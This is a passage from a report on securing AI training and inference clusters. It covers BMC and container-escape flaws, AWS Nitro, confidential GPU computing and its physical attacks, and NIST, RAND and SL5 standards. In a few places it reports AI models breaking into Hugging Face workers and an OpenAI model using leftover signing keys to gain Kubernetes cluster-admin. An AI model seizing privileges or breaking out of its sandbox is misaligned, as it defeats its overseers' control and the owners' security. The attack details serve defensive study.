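IBM responded by reinstalling the firmware on every BMC, erasing the logs and changing the passwords before the server went to another customer. The Register (2019) reported that IBM had found no sign that anyone had exploited the weakness. IBM rated the problem as low severity, whereas Eclypsium scored it 9.3. The higher score makes sense given what the BMC can do to the server, though an attacker would have had little control over who received the machine next.

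SemiAnalysis recommends the same treatment for DPUs. NVIDIA's *Security and Identity Management* (2026) requires the clouds from which NVIDIA rents capacity to erase drives between tenants, wipe memory, including GPU memory, and reset the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server. The cleaning rule does not name DPU or BMC firmware, though "any persistent or volatile memory" could be read to include it. For requirements that are hard to test, NVIDIA (2026) relies on providers' self-assessments, which are then reviewed.

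Doing all this by hand for thousands of servers would be slow and error-prone. NVIDIA's *What is NICo?* describes an open-source program that automates it. NICo manages the firmware of the server, its BMC and its DPU, cleans machines between tenants, and separates tenants on Ethernet, InfiniBand and the links between GPUs.

NICo is therefore another part of the control layer, underneath Kubernetes. It manages the BMCs' passwords, and each DPU checks NICo's central service for new network settings every 30 seconds. An intruder who took over that service could probably remove the separation between tenants across a whole site within minutes. Adopting NICo removes many small opportunities for error, but the provider then has to defend one central system as carefully as a company should defend vCenter.

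### The MegaRAC flaw

Attackers have also exploited a BMC flaw outside the laboratory. The flaw, CVE-2024-54085, is in MegaRAC, BMC software that AMI supplies to many server manufacturers. It let anyone who could reach the BMC's management interface become its administrator without a password. *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain*, published by Eclypsium in March 2025, described the flaw. Eclypsium confirmed it on models from HPE and Asus, found the same weakness in an ASRock Rack device's code, and expected more devices to be affected.

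A search found about 1,000 MegaRAC interfaces on the public internet that might have been vulnerable. This count is a poor estimate of the number at risk, because an attacker can also reach the interface from inside the management network or from the server itself. Someone renting a vulnerable bare-metal server might therefore have been able to attack its BMC without connecting to it over an outside network.

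The attacker might move from one BMC to others on the same management network. Eclypsium warns that the attacker could then force every server on that network to restart continually, and that the operators might be unable to stop it remotely. Spare servers normally let a training job recover from a hardware failure, but they would not help if their BMCs were on the same network.

CISA (2025) added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June 2025, three months after Eclypsium had said it knew of no attacks. It was the first BMC flaw on the list, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. CISA's short notice is good evidence that someone exploited the flaw, but it does not identify the victims or describe what the attackers did, so it does not show whether they attacked an AI cluster.

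Federal civilian agencies had until 16 July to act, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*. CISA urged everyone else to do the same, but the deadline did not bind private cloud companies. The repair was slow because AMI sent its fix to the manufacturers, each manufacturer had to build an update for its own servers, and the owners then had to take those servers out of service to install the update.

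Keeping BMCs on a restricted network reduces the risk while owners wait. NVIDIA requires this of the clouds it rents from, and administrators must connect through one hardened server. Some providers had not restricted their BMC networks, and Nanos and colleagues list open BMC networks among the ways they could see information about other tenants.

### A container escape that stopped at a virtual machine

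The NVIDIA Container Toolkit lets containers use a server's GPUs. In July 2025 Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* disclosed CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in the toolkit with a severity score of 9.0. A toolkit program with root rights accepted settings from the container's image, the package of files from which the container starts. Whoever built the image could use those settings to take control of the operating system the container runs on.

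Wiz's researchers had reported the flaw in May through a hacking competition. NVIDIA published its advisory and a corrected version on 15 July. The attack arrived inside the container image, so even a server that was off the internet was vulnerable. The flaw was most dangerous for cloud services that let customers run their own containers on shared GPU servers, where one customer could have reached every other customer's data and models on the machine.

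SemiAnalysis still found the flaw at several providers in 2026. Its testers escaped from the container and gained root access to the operating system underneath, which in these cases ran inside a virtual machine. They did not try to go further. If the providers had used containers alone, the same escape would have given the testers control of the physical server.

| How the provider separates tenants | What a container escape gives the attacker | What still protects other tenants |
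|---|---|---|
| Containers on a shared server | The server and all its tenants' containers | The network around the server |
| Containers inside each tenant's own virtual machine | That tenant's virtual machine | The hypervisor, then the network |
| A bare-metal server for each tenant | That tenant's server | The DPU, the BMC's restrictions and cleaning between tenants |

For a provider that puts several tenants on one server, the hypervisor is a defence as well as a possible point of failure, because after escaping a container an attacker needs a second, different flaw to get out of the virtual machine. Wiz advises providers to assume that containers will fail and to put at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualisation, behind them.

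Nobody attacked that barrier, so the test did not measure its strength. Nanos and colleagues also mention breaking out of virtual machines in their opening summary, but give no details. Other researchers have shown that AI models can now find and exploit hypervisor flaws, so running containers inside a virtual machine does not justify leaving the container software unpatched.

Only a few providers had an automated way to follow security notices. Most updated on a fixed schedule, monthly or less often. Even Microsoft's Azure had an outdated NVIDIA driver in its Slurm and Kubernetes environments, though it passed the version checks for its container software. SemiAnalysis knew of only one neocloud, Together, that paid outsiders for reporting flaws.

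SemiAnalysis argues that monthly updates are too slow now that AI models can turn a published description of a flaw into a working attack. Its figures give limited support for a wider change, since the number of published flaws in widely used AI software such as PyTorch and Kubernetes had not clearly risen. The toolkit flaw had been public for nine months when the tests began, so monthly updates would have removed it if providers had applied them.

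### Why frontier laboratories ask for bare metal

According to Nanos and colleagues, the companies that train the most advanced models generally choose bare metal when they rent from neoclouds, and tend to limit the provider's staff to read-only access. Customers who share servers face a different risk, so this choice need not contradict the evidence in favour of virtual machines. A laboratory that rents whole servers does not share them with strangers, so a hypervisor would protect it from few outsiders. The hypervisor would also give the provider's software a way to read the memory that holds the model's weights.

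Cost and convenience also affect whether providers use virtual machines. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0* explains that CoreWeave uses bare metal because nearly all its customers rent complete servers, usually with eight GPUs, so it doesn't need to split servers between customers. Nebius and Crusoe don't split their servers either, but they keep virtual machines for easier storage management and for network isolation.

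In one of the clusters with wrong partition keys, the provider kept a single key that gave it root access to every server. Anyone who stole that key could have read the tenant's data and changed its training programs without finding a software flaw, which is why a laboratory would want to limit the provider's access.

Read-only access prevents the provider's staff from changing a training run, but they can still copy a model if they can read the storage that holds its checkpoints. A laboratory therefore has to restrict what the provider can read as well as what it can change. Even then, the provider usually runs the BMCs and the network and has physical access to the servers, and operating system permissions do not limit any of these.

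## AWS Nitro and confidential computing: limiting what the operator's systems can reach

Two designs are meant to stop a provider's staff, or an intruder who has stolen their logins, from copying a customer's model. AWS rebuilt its servers so that its administrators have no command that reads a customer's data. Confidential computing uses features of the processor and the GPU to keep a workload's memory unreadable to the host's software. Under either design, whoever controls the operator's systems can still switch the machine off.

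### How AWS divided its servers

Older hypervisors such as Xen relied on a privileged management system, called Dom0, that ran on the same processor as the customers' guests. It contained the device drivers and the administrators' tools, so anyone who took it over controlled the whole host. AWS moved Dom0's work onto separate hardware in stages. According to AWS's *The Nitro System journey*, the C5 machines of 2017 were the first with no Dom0. The resulting Nitro System underlies every type of virtual machine that AWS has launched since early 2018 on EC2, its server rental service (*The Security Design of the AWS Nitro System*, AWS, 2024).

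Most of the old management work now runs on Nitro cards, small computers inside the server that resemble DPUs. Some handle network traffic and others disks. The cards encrypt stored data, and the keys exist unencrypted only in the cards' protected memory.

The Nitro Controller, a card in the server, is the server's only link to AWS's management systems. It checks that the sender of each command has permission, and logs the command. A separate security chip extends the controller's control to the main board and blocks changes to the board's permanent firmware. This should prevent a bare-metal customer from leaving altered firmware for the next customer, which Eclypsium did at IBM.

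The hypervisor that remains on the main processor is a reduced version of KVM. AWS's documentation lists three jobs for it: carrying out commands such as start and stop, dividing up memory and processor cores, and connecting each guest to its share of the cards. It has no command line, no network software and no general file system. It also reserves processor cores for one guest at a time, which limits leaks through shared caches.

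When a customer starts a virtual machine, EC2's control plane sends an authorised command to the Nitro Controller, which passes it to the hypervisor over a private channel. The result comes back the same way. AWS's *Passive communications design* explains that neither the hypervisor nor the controller ever initiates communication. Even logs and performance figures stay on the server until the control plane requests them. An unexpected outgoing message therefore indicates a fault or an intruder, and AWS has set up alarms for such messages.

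An intruder in vCenter can reset a host's root password and then open any guest's disk. A Nitro host has no root login to reset, and none of its administrative commands returns the contents of a customer's memory or encrypted disks. This design also makes faults harder to investigate, because AWS engineers cannot log in to a faulty production server. AWS says that in rare cases it has to reproduce the problem with the customer on separate test hardware.

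AWS says the restrictions also cover its AI servers, both those with NVIDIA GPUs and those with its own Trainium chips (quoted in AWSInsider, 2024).

Nitro protects much less against someone who steals a customer's administrator login, since that person can do whatever the administrator could. To address this, AWS offers Nitro Enclaves, isolated compartments inside a customer's virtual machine that have no remote login or permanent storage. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) warns customers to treat a break-in to any part of an enclave as a break-in to the whole, and notes that they must still trust the hypervisor.

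### NCC Group's review of the design

AWS hired the British security consultancy NCC Group to check seven claims about administrators' access, and the reviewers upheld all of them. AWS claims, among other things, that none of its employees can log in to a host, that no administrative command can reach customer content, that it logs every use of those commands, and that hosts run only software it has tested and signed. Liguori presents the result as confirmation of the company's promises in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*.

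The review was narrower than its title suggests. In *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs*, the German edition of the report, Redford and Kuan (2023) say they interviewed Nitro's engineers and read AWS's internal design documents over a few months. They did not test a server or examine the code in detail, and they could not guarantee that AWS had built what the documents described. They also excluded the hypervisor, the cards and their firmware, the physical security of the data centres, and most of the EC2 control plane.

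Their findings are good evidence that AWS did not design a way in for its staff, but provide little evidence about whether a programming error has created one.

The report also describes how AWS limits misuse of the commands that do exist. An administrator needs a token that expires quickly and works only on named resources. Quotas restrict how many machines one person's misuse can affect. Redford and Kuan write that AWS designed the system so that a malicious act would do about as much harm as a minor hardware failure. A vCenter administrator who can delete every machine in a data centre has no such limit. But AWS's quotas restrict individual administrators, and the review did not assess what an intruder could do with the EC2 control plane itself.

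### What AWS proved about its isolation code

In December 2025 AWS announced a mathematical proof meant to rule out programming errors in the code that isolates guests. The proof covers the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small program that sits beneath the rest of the hypervisor and controls the tables that determine which memory each guest can reach. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains that the larger hypervisor still controls when virtual machines are created, moved and scheduled, but can no longer touch a guest's data directly. It must instead send requests to the engine, which checks each one.

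Engineers normally test such software on a large number of cases. A formal proof covers every possible case within its assumptions, and a computer program checks each step of the reasoning. AWS proved that:

- each verified operation finishes and does exactly what its specification requires;
- the code never crashes or writes outside the memory it is supposed to use;
- operations on one virtual machine do not change another's private data;
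- an observer learns nothing about a guest's private data beyond what the design deliberately releases.

The proof of secrecy compares two machines that look identical from outside but hold different secrets. If an operation could make them look different, an observer could learn something about the secret. AWS proved that the verified operations never make the machines look different.

Memory errors of the kind the second item rules out have caused many virtual machine escapes. AI models have become good at finding these errors, so a proof that none exist matters more than it did a few years ago.

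The proof does not yet cover the whole engine. Chong, Dockins and colleagues (2026) report that it covers the main operations for managing virtual machines, power management, various utility functions and part of the handling of memory faults. They had not yet verified the code for managing PCI devices or for imitating a guest's interrupt controller. An earlier announcement, *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025), described the proof as covering all operations, but the later account is more specific and more likely to be accurate. The proof has meanwhile grown from about 260,000 lines to 330,000.

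Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, adds that the result depends on the hardware and the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) working correctly. A processor leak that breaks the hardware assumption could still expose a guest. AWS plans to let outsiders inspect the code and proofs.

The larger limitation for AI developers is that AWS released the engine, in June 2026, on general-purpose servers for work such as databases. These servers use AWS's Graviton5 processor, which InfoQ (2026) describes as the first in a major public cloud with formally verified isolation. GPUs usually connect to a server as PCI devices, so the proof would need to cover the code that handles those devices before it could provide much assurance about an AI cluster.

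### Memory that the host's software cannot read

Nitro's customers still have to trust AWS's hypervisor, even if they no longer have to trust each administrator. Confidential computing is meant to protect a workload from a hostile hypervisor, but the customer has to trust the chip manufacturers instead.

With Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor and the host's operating system never have. A snapshot of the machine would therefore contain encrypted data.

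A processor cannot protect model weights after sending them to an ordinary GPU, so NVIDIA added a confidential mode to its Hopper and Blackwell chips. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) describes how data moves between the protected virtual machine and the protected GPU. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so software encrypts the data and places it in a shared staging area, and the receiving side decrypts it. On servers with several Blackwell GPUs, the links between the GPUs are also encrypted.

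Accounts differ on whether the GPU encrypts data in its own memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that it does. Yin and Wang, citing earlier research on the design, say that the hardware blocks outside access to the memory but does not encrypt its contents. In both accounts, the host's software cannot access the data.

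Even with encryption, a customer needs to know what is running inside the protected machine, because an intruder could start an encrypted virtual machine containing a program that copies everything it receives. Attestation lets the customer check the hardware and software remotely before sending any secrets. As the machine starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the software, called a measurement, and signs it with a key certified by the manufacturer. The GPU produces its own signed report.

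### Releasing weights to a rented machine

Suppose a company wants to serve a private model on a provider's GPUs. The details vary between products, but the process would look roughly like this:

1. The company builds a disk image with the software that will run the model, leaves out any remote login, and adds the image's measurement to a list of approved software.
2. It encrypts the weights and uploads them to the provider's storage. The decryption key stays in a key service that the provider does not control.
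3. The provider starts the image as a confidential virtual machine, with its GPUs in confidential mode.
4. The machine asks the key service for the key and sends the reports from the processor and GPUs. The reports include a random number that the service has just chosen, so nobody can reuse an old report.
5. The service checks the manufacturers' signatures, the state of the GPUs and the age of the firmware, and looks for the measurement on the approved list.
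6. If everything matches, it sends the key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine. The machine decrypts the weights and loads them onto the GPUs.

An intruder who controls the provider's host can copy the encrypted file but cannot read it. If the intruder changes the image, the measurement changes too, and the key service refuses the request.

AWS has its own version for ordinary EC2 machines. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) dates it to 2025 and suggests using it to protect model weights from operators. The check is similar to the one with TDX, but the customer relies on AWS's hardware and software, rather than on Intel, for an accurate report.

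Attestation identifies the software that started but does not show that it is safe. At Hugging Face, the models broke into workers that were running the company's own programs. A key service would have approved those workers, because nobody had altered the programs before they started. A model owner still has to find and fix flaws in its approved image, which should contain as little software as possible.

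### What confidential mode costs

Confidential computing hardly slows the GPU itself. Yin and Wang measured 99.8% of normal speed for the main type of AI calculation on NVIDIA's B300. Data transfers slowed much more. Transfers from the processor to one GPU fell from about 55 gigabytes a second to 11, and software could no longer speed them up by running several at once in the usual way.

Small instructions also take longer to send. Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction sent to the B200 GPU took about 16 microseconds, up from 3.5. Software that sends hundreds of instructions for every word it generates therefore slows down badly, while software that records the whole sequence and sends it once loses very little speed.

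| Work | Tested by | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Running a large model on four B200s, tuned software | Asad and Grunseid | 1.5% less output |
| The same model on eight B200s | Asad and Grunseid | About 3% less output |
| The same eight B200s, short answers | Asad and Grunseid | 14% less output |
| A small model on one B200, unmodified software | Asad and Grunseid | 35–39% less output |
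| Running models on B300s, before tuning | Yin and Wang | 13–27% less output |
| Training on eight B200s, 16-bit numbers | Asad and Grunseid | Each step takes 11–13% longer |

Both teams work for confidential computing companies, Confidential.ai and Phala, so they have a reason to show that the overhead is manageable. Asad and Grunseid compared the same machine with the protection on and off, and repeated their main tests. Yin and Wang had the B300 hardware only briefly, so many of their B300 figures come from single runs and are more reliable for large effects than for small ones.

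The two sets of results are compatible if most of the loss comes from software written for ordinary GPUs. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost speed in one test by changing a single setting. They also cut the time to load a 59-gigabyte model from 287 seconds to about 8. A customer who turns on confidential mode without adjusting the software may see the larger losses and conclude that the protection slows their work too much.

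Training is harder to speed up because the GPUs constantly exchange data over encrypted links. At the rates in the table, a 90-day training run would take 100 to 102 days. With 8-bit numbers, which developers use to save time, each step took 24% longer.

Confidential mode also disables the tools that engineers use to time the GPU's work in detail, because those tools could leak information. AWS accepted a similar loss of visibility in exchange for security when it gave up logging in to faulty servers.

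### From one server to a training cluster

A customer can already rent a single protected GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) notes that Google Cloud offers confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA's H100.

Using several GPUs together was awkward on Hopper, because a provider had to give one tenant the whole connected group. Blackwell servers can divide their eight GPUs into protected groups of one, two, four or eight. Yin and Wang ran two separate pairs at the same time on a B300 server, and each tenant could see only its own GPUs. Groups of four started correctly, but the team did not run calculations on them, and a software fault prevented a full test of all eight. Asad and Grunseid, however, trained and ran models on eight B200s in confidential mode.

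Fabric Manager, the program that sets up the connections between the GPUs, runs on the host. The tenant can check the processor, the GPUs and the apparent health of the connections, but has no signed evidence of which version of Fabric Manager is running or how it has routed the traffic. Part of the control layer is therefore outside the protection that is supposed to make that layer harmless. Yin and Wang advise providers to tell customers that this evidence is missing.

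The largest gap for AI training is between servers. Large clusters normally let network cards read and write GPU memory directly. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this, so data must pass through the processors at each end and the slow encrypted channel. Neither team measured the effect. A training job on thousands of GPUs uses that network at every step, so the loss could be far greater than the 11–13% loss within one server.

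A new standard called TDISP should eventually let GPUs and network cards exchange data directly inside the protected area, but the systems the two teams tested did not yet support it. As of mid-2026, published evidence supported using confidential computing to run a finished model on one server, but had not shown it to be practical for training a frontier model across a cluster.

### The physical attacks of 2025

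In autumn 2025 researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that defeat the processor's protection by placing a device between the processor and its memory. All three need physical access to the server. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), Battering RAM and WireTap worked on an earlier Intel technology, SGX, in servers with older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail extended WireTap to DDR5, which current servers use.

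Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built the device in *TEE.fail* from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. An earlier estimate for such equipment was about $170,000. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, says the attack takes about 15 minutes and that the previous version of the attack cost the same. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) says the attacker must also control the server's operating system. A dishonest operator already has that control, as well as physical access to the server.

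The team extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel server, which let them sign false reports for machines that had no protection. They then passed the checks while running AI software unprotected, by presenting a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. They also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on a current AMD processor.

The consequences resemble those of a stolen vCenter or Microsoft signing key. In the weight-release process above, the key service would receive valid signatures and an approved measurement, and would send the weights' key to a machine that the attacker can read. If the service accepts keys from all trusted Intel machines, a key taken from any of them might work, so the attacker need not have touched the provider's servers.

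Intel replied that its technology is not meant to prevent physical attacks of this kind. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says that the company plans no fix. Wombatech reports that NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks, and criticises all three companies for not stating this prominently. Chuang and colleagues expect the weakness to last, because the encryption always turns the same data at the same location into the same scrambled output, and Intel has told them that it cannot change this with an update.

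The exclusion is reasonable for a company worried about remote intruders. Armory Castle controlled its victims' hosts but, as far as anyone has reported, never had physical access to them. The exclusion is less reassuring for a laboratory that wants protection from the provider, or from a government that could enter the building. Such a customer still depends on guards and locked cages, as AWS's customers do. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* relies on strict control of entry to its data centres.

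Some users of the technology have responded by checking where a processor is as well as whether it is genuine. Chuang and colleagues describe services that confirm a machine is in a known cloud, and stricter ones that release secrets only to listed processors in secure locations. A model owner could ask its provider for such a list. Checking processors against it would stop an attacker from using a key taken from a second-hand server, but not one taken from a server on the list.

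### What a hostile host can still do

| Harm | Nitro System | Confidential computing with attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets read | Administrators have no command for it; the customer relies on AWS's software | Host software sees scrambled data; physical access may expose keys |
| Results altered | Hosts accept only signed software; a harmful signed update could still alter results | Altered software gets no keys; the host may be able to supply an out-of-date saved copy |
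| Service stopped | AWS's control plane can stop any machine; quotas limit each administrator | The host can stop the machine, withhold GPUs or delete encrypted files |

Neither design does much about the last row. A host has to be able to stop a guest, for example to repair the server, and an attacker can delete a file without being able to read it. A ransomware group that took over a provider could not steal a properly protected model, but it could halt the service and destroy every encrypted checkpoint within reach. The owner would still need copies of the checkpoints and their keys, held under separate authority.

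The key service is another point of failure. If it goes down, machines that already have their keys can keep running, but none can restart. A large training job that loses a server every few hours would soon need a replacement, and the replacement could not read the checkpoint. A similar dependency locked OpenAI's engineers out of their clusters in 2024, so an owner should test what happens when the key service is down.

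The approved list deserves the most protection. Anyone who can add an entry can have the weights released to a program that copies them, and the processor will correctly confirm that this program is running. This attack requires neither a flaw in the hypervisor nor access to the provider. Old entries can also be dangerous. If the owner fixes a flaw in its software but leaves the earlier version on the list, an intruder who controls the host can start that version and exploit the flaw, much as Storm-0558 used a key that Microsoft should have retired.

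AWS's process for signing and distributing Nitro software is in a comparable position, because it can change the hypervisor beneath running machines. Redford and Kuan found that the design prevents any single administrator or developer from inserting unauthorised code. A model owner could apply the same rule to its own list by requiring two people to approve each change and keeping the list inaccessible to the accounts that run the cluster.

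## Security standards for AI and supercomputing clusters

Security specialists now propose rules for whole AI clusters, including two-person approval. NIST has published guidance for supercomputers, which have much the same design as training clusters. RAND, an American policy research organisation, has defined five levels of protection for model weights, and a nonprofit group is turning the highest level into detailed requirements. Private companies can choose whether to follow any of this. Most of it deals with model theft and offers much less protection against tampering with a model's training.

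### A separate zone for administrators

*High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) divides a supercomputer into four zones. Users log in and transfer files through the access zone, the only one with a direct connection to outside networks. Their jobs run in the computing zone and use files in the storage zone. The control layer runs in the management zone, which contains the scheduler (such as Slurm or Kubernetes), the settings for every other machine, and the system's logs.

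Ordinary users never need to log in to the management zone, so operators can apply stricter rules there without slowing research. Administrators enter through a hardened gateway server or a private connection with a separate login. Operators often give even fewer people access to the systems that hold the cluster's configuration.

An intruder may be able to do serious damage without entering the management zone. Depending on the settings, root access on one computing server may give root access on all of them. A rogue machine that can attach to the shared file system gains complete control of its data.

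NIST followed this conceptual guide with an overlay, SP 800-234, which explains how to apply NIST's general catalogue of security controls to supercomputers. NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Working Group* page dates the final version to 4 May 2026. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) adapt 60 controls, starting from NIST's baseline for systems of "moderate" impact, where a breach would do serious but not catastrophic harm. That baseline is low for a cluster that trains the most advanced models.

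*High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025, public draft) sets much stricter rules for administrators' systems than for the places where researchers work.

| Control | Management zone | Access and computing zones |
|---|---|---|
| Who may enter | Administrators only | Authorised users, who can reach only the computing servers that the scheduler assigns them |
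| Repeated login checks | Normal | Operators may relax them to avoid interrupting long jobs |
| Users' own software | Forbidden | Allowed, without special privileges |
| Detail of logs | Highest priority | Second priority for access, lowest for computing |

The draft also recommends that administrators reach the management zone by a path that users do not share. In the 2024 guide, an administrator might log in to a public login server first and continue from there. The intruders who attacked Europe's supercomputers in 2020 replaced the login program on some of their login servers, so an administrator who used one could have given the intruders a password.

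Some of the looser rules suit a university better than an AI company. Guo and colleagues accept that operators may be unable to encrypt traffic inside the cluster, back up all its data or regularly check stored files for changes. They also give detailed logging the lowest priority in the storage and computing zones. An AI developer keeps its checkpoints in the storage zone and trains its models in the computing zone, so a thief or saboteur could do all the damage in the two zones with the least detailed logs.

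### NIST's draft for AI data centres

In July 2026 NIST published a separate draft on AI data centres, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which says that the field lacks established standards, guidelines and best practices. The draft keeps the four zones but adds tasks to the management zone, including detecting unusual activity and checking compliance with regulations. This should help defenders notice an intrusion, but it also puts more sensitive records in the part of the cluster that an intruder would most want to control.

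Guo and Tomlinson cover many of the dangers in the public cases, including vulnerable BMCs and escapes from containers and virtual machines. They count AI agents as possible insiders because agents can act on their own with access to internal systems. They recommend that a person give final approval for critical actions, such as deploying a new model. They also note that some high-security sites can limit how fast data passes through their gateways.

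The draft is a threat analysis with basic recommendations, intended as groundwork for more specific guidelines. NIST accepted comments until 25 September. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, suggests that the resulting expectations could be included in federal purchasing requirements. That would give companies a stronger reason to comply than voluntary guidance does.

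It is hard to tell how widely operators follow the existing guidance. Guo and Tomlinson say that the supercomputing community has received the overlay well, but they give no figures, and Guo helped write the overlay. More documents are on the way. A workshop agenda that NIST (2026) posted in July lists talks on a RAND standard for the third security level, an overlay for the fifth, and a framework from NIST's AI centre.

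### Five levels of protection for model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines each numbered level by the kind of attacker that a developer should be able to stop. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. It identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

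| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organisations, in their routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
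| SL5 | The most capable of those organisations, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Stopping UNC3944 would take defences at around SL3. Stopping a state-backed group such as Armory Castle might take SL4 or SL5, depending on how much its government wanted the model.

RAND recommends keeping model weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can read them. Most staff need to use a model but don't need to copy it, so a developer can give them an interface that returns answers without exposing the weights. For the highest security level, RAND proposes isolated networks and a physical limit on outgoing data.

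Kubernetes and Slurm administrators can often bypass a restricted interface, so a developer has to count them among the people with access to the model, even if they never open a checkpoint in their normal work.

RAND focused on model weights partly because their size makes them easier to protect, while a model's architecture is small enough for an engineer to remember. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) addresses the harder problem of protecting research methods, which someone can reveal in a brief conversation, and proposes five parallel levels of protection for them.

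### What SL5 would require

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, wants AI laboratories to be able to reach the top security level by 2028 or 2029. The first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and new hardware.

The standards would cut the whole development network off from the internet. Inside it, machines that need to read the model weights would sit in smaller "Weight Enclaves", where only tested and signed code could run. Researchers could still run quick experiments elsewhere on the network. AI accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) would have to keep their memory private even from a host that an intruder fully controls. An intruder in the scheduler could then stop a job but would find it much harder to copy the model.

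Hardware would also limit how fast data could leave an enclave, even if an intruder had defeated every other control. The draft lets each laboratory choose the limit. At about 24 kilobytes a second, stealing the 758 GB of weights in the K2 Team's largest model would take a year. If the thief could compress the weights to a quarter of their size, it would take only three months.

At that speed, an enclave could still send out about 4,000 words a second, which might be enough for a small research team but not for a public service with millions of users. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the outputs people need from it. Their main example is a laboratory that uses AI to automate its own research, where serving outside customers matters less.

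The limit does little to protect small secrets such as keys, so the draft also requires accelerators to store their keys in hardware that the host cannot read.

### Two-person approval

Thiergart and colleagues expect laboratories to require two people to authorise sensitive operations, especially those involving a protected model or its keys. For operations on the weights, one of the two must hold the highest of five staff clearances. Requiring two people makes it harder for one dishonest employee, or an intruder with one stolen account, to steal the model.

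A laboratory can enforce the two-person rule with software that holds a request until a second person approves it, or by splitting a key so that each person has only part of it. Splitting the key gives better protection if an intruder takes over the management server. Armory Castle bypassed vCenter's login check, and an intruder with that much control might also bypass an approval program on the same server. The intruder could not take a complete key from the server if it had never held one.

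Two-person approval might have hindered UNC3944, which would have had to take over a second administrator's account. It would have been less useful at Hugging Face, where the intruding models mostly used programs' credentials. People cannot approve every request a storage driver makes, so the operator has to restrict what the driver may do.

A two-person rule can also delay an urgent repair. An operator could require two people for weight exports but let one person stop a job or disconnect a network. That would keep emergency responses fast without making theft easier, but someone with a single stolen account could still cause an outage.

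### What laboratories have promised

Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025, with the release of Claude Opus 4. They include two-person approval for access to model weights and limits on outgoing data. Anthropic designed them mainly to stop attackers without a state's resources, so their goal is closer to RAND's SL3 than to SL5.

*Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, published by OpenAI in 2024, proposed six measures, including keeping weights encrypted until they reach an authorised GPU and isolating AI systems from untrusted networks. These were proposals for the industry to develop, so they do not show what OpenAI had installed. In July 2026 one of OpenAI's own models used leftover signing-key material to gain the cluster-admin role in the company's Kubernetes system, which showed that its internal separation still had serious weaknesses.

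### Cost, speed and outside checks

Researchers may resist rules that slow them down. Guo and colleagues observe in the 2024 guide that supercomputer users may value security only as long as it does not significantly impede their work. Thiergart and colleagues try to limit the disruption by allowing rapid experiments outside the enclaves. This helps less with research on a model's internal workings, which requires access to the weights. Researchers would have to get each program tested and signed before running it inside an enclave, so they could not write and run code interactively there.

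Training across several sites is a larger problem. The draft confines each enclave to one facility and forbids direct network links between enclaves, so staff would have to move large amounts of data between them on encrypted disks. Meta's researchers expect training to grow by spreading single jobs over distant regions, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that their rule might make this infeasible. They have asked for evidence on whether network links could be secure enough, and for other ways to organise the work.

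The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that ordinary monitoring tools may not cope with the volume of data in an AI cluster, and notes that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about how to contain an intrusion. The draft overlay for supercomputers offers a partial solution to the first problem, inspecting a copy of the traffic while the original continues at full speed. Defenders can then detect a theft without slowing training, though perhaps only after some of the data has left.

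The hardware that SL5 needs will take years to develop. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs still depends on the server's main processor, and that manufacturers do not promise protection against physical attacks. They therefore want laboratories to negotiate with chip makers and plan buildings now, so that a laboratory could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. They do not know whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time.

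Outside verification is weak as well. Under the draft, a laboratory's own security chief or site manager could certify its buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues question how much assurance this would provide. They also doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough to stop a determined foreign government. Vetting at that level may require help from the laboratory's own government. Security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the work, which should make the requirements more practical, but the draft states that contributing does not necessarily imply endorsement.

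### Tampering with training

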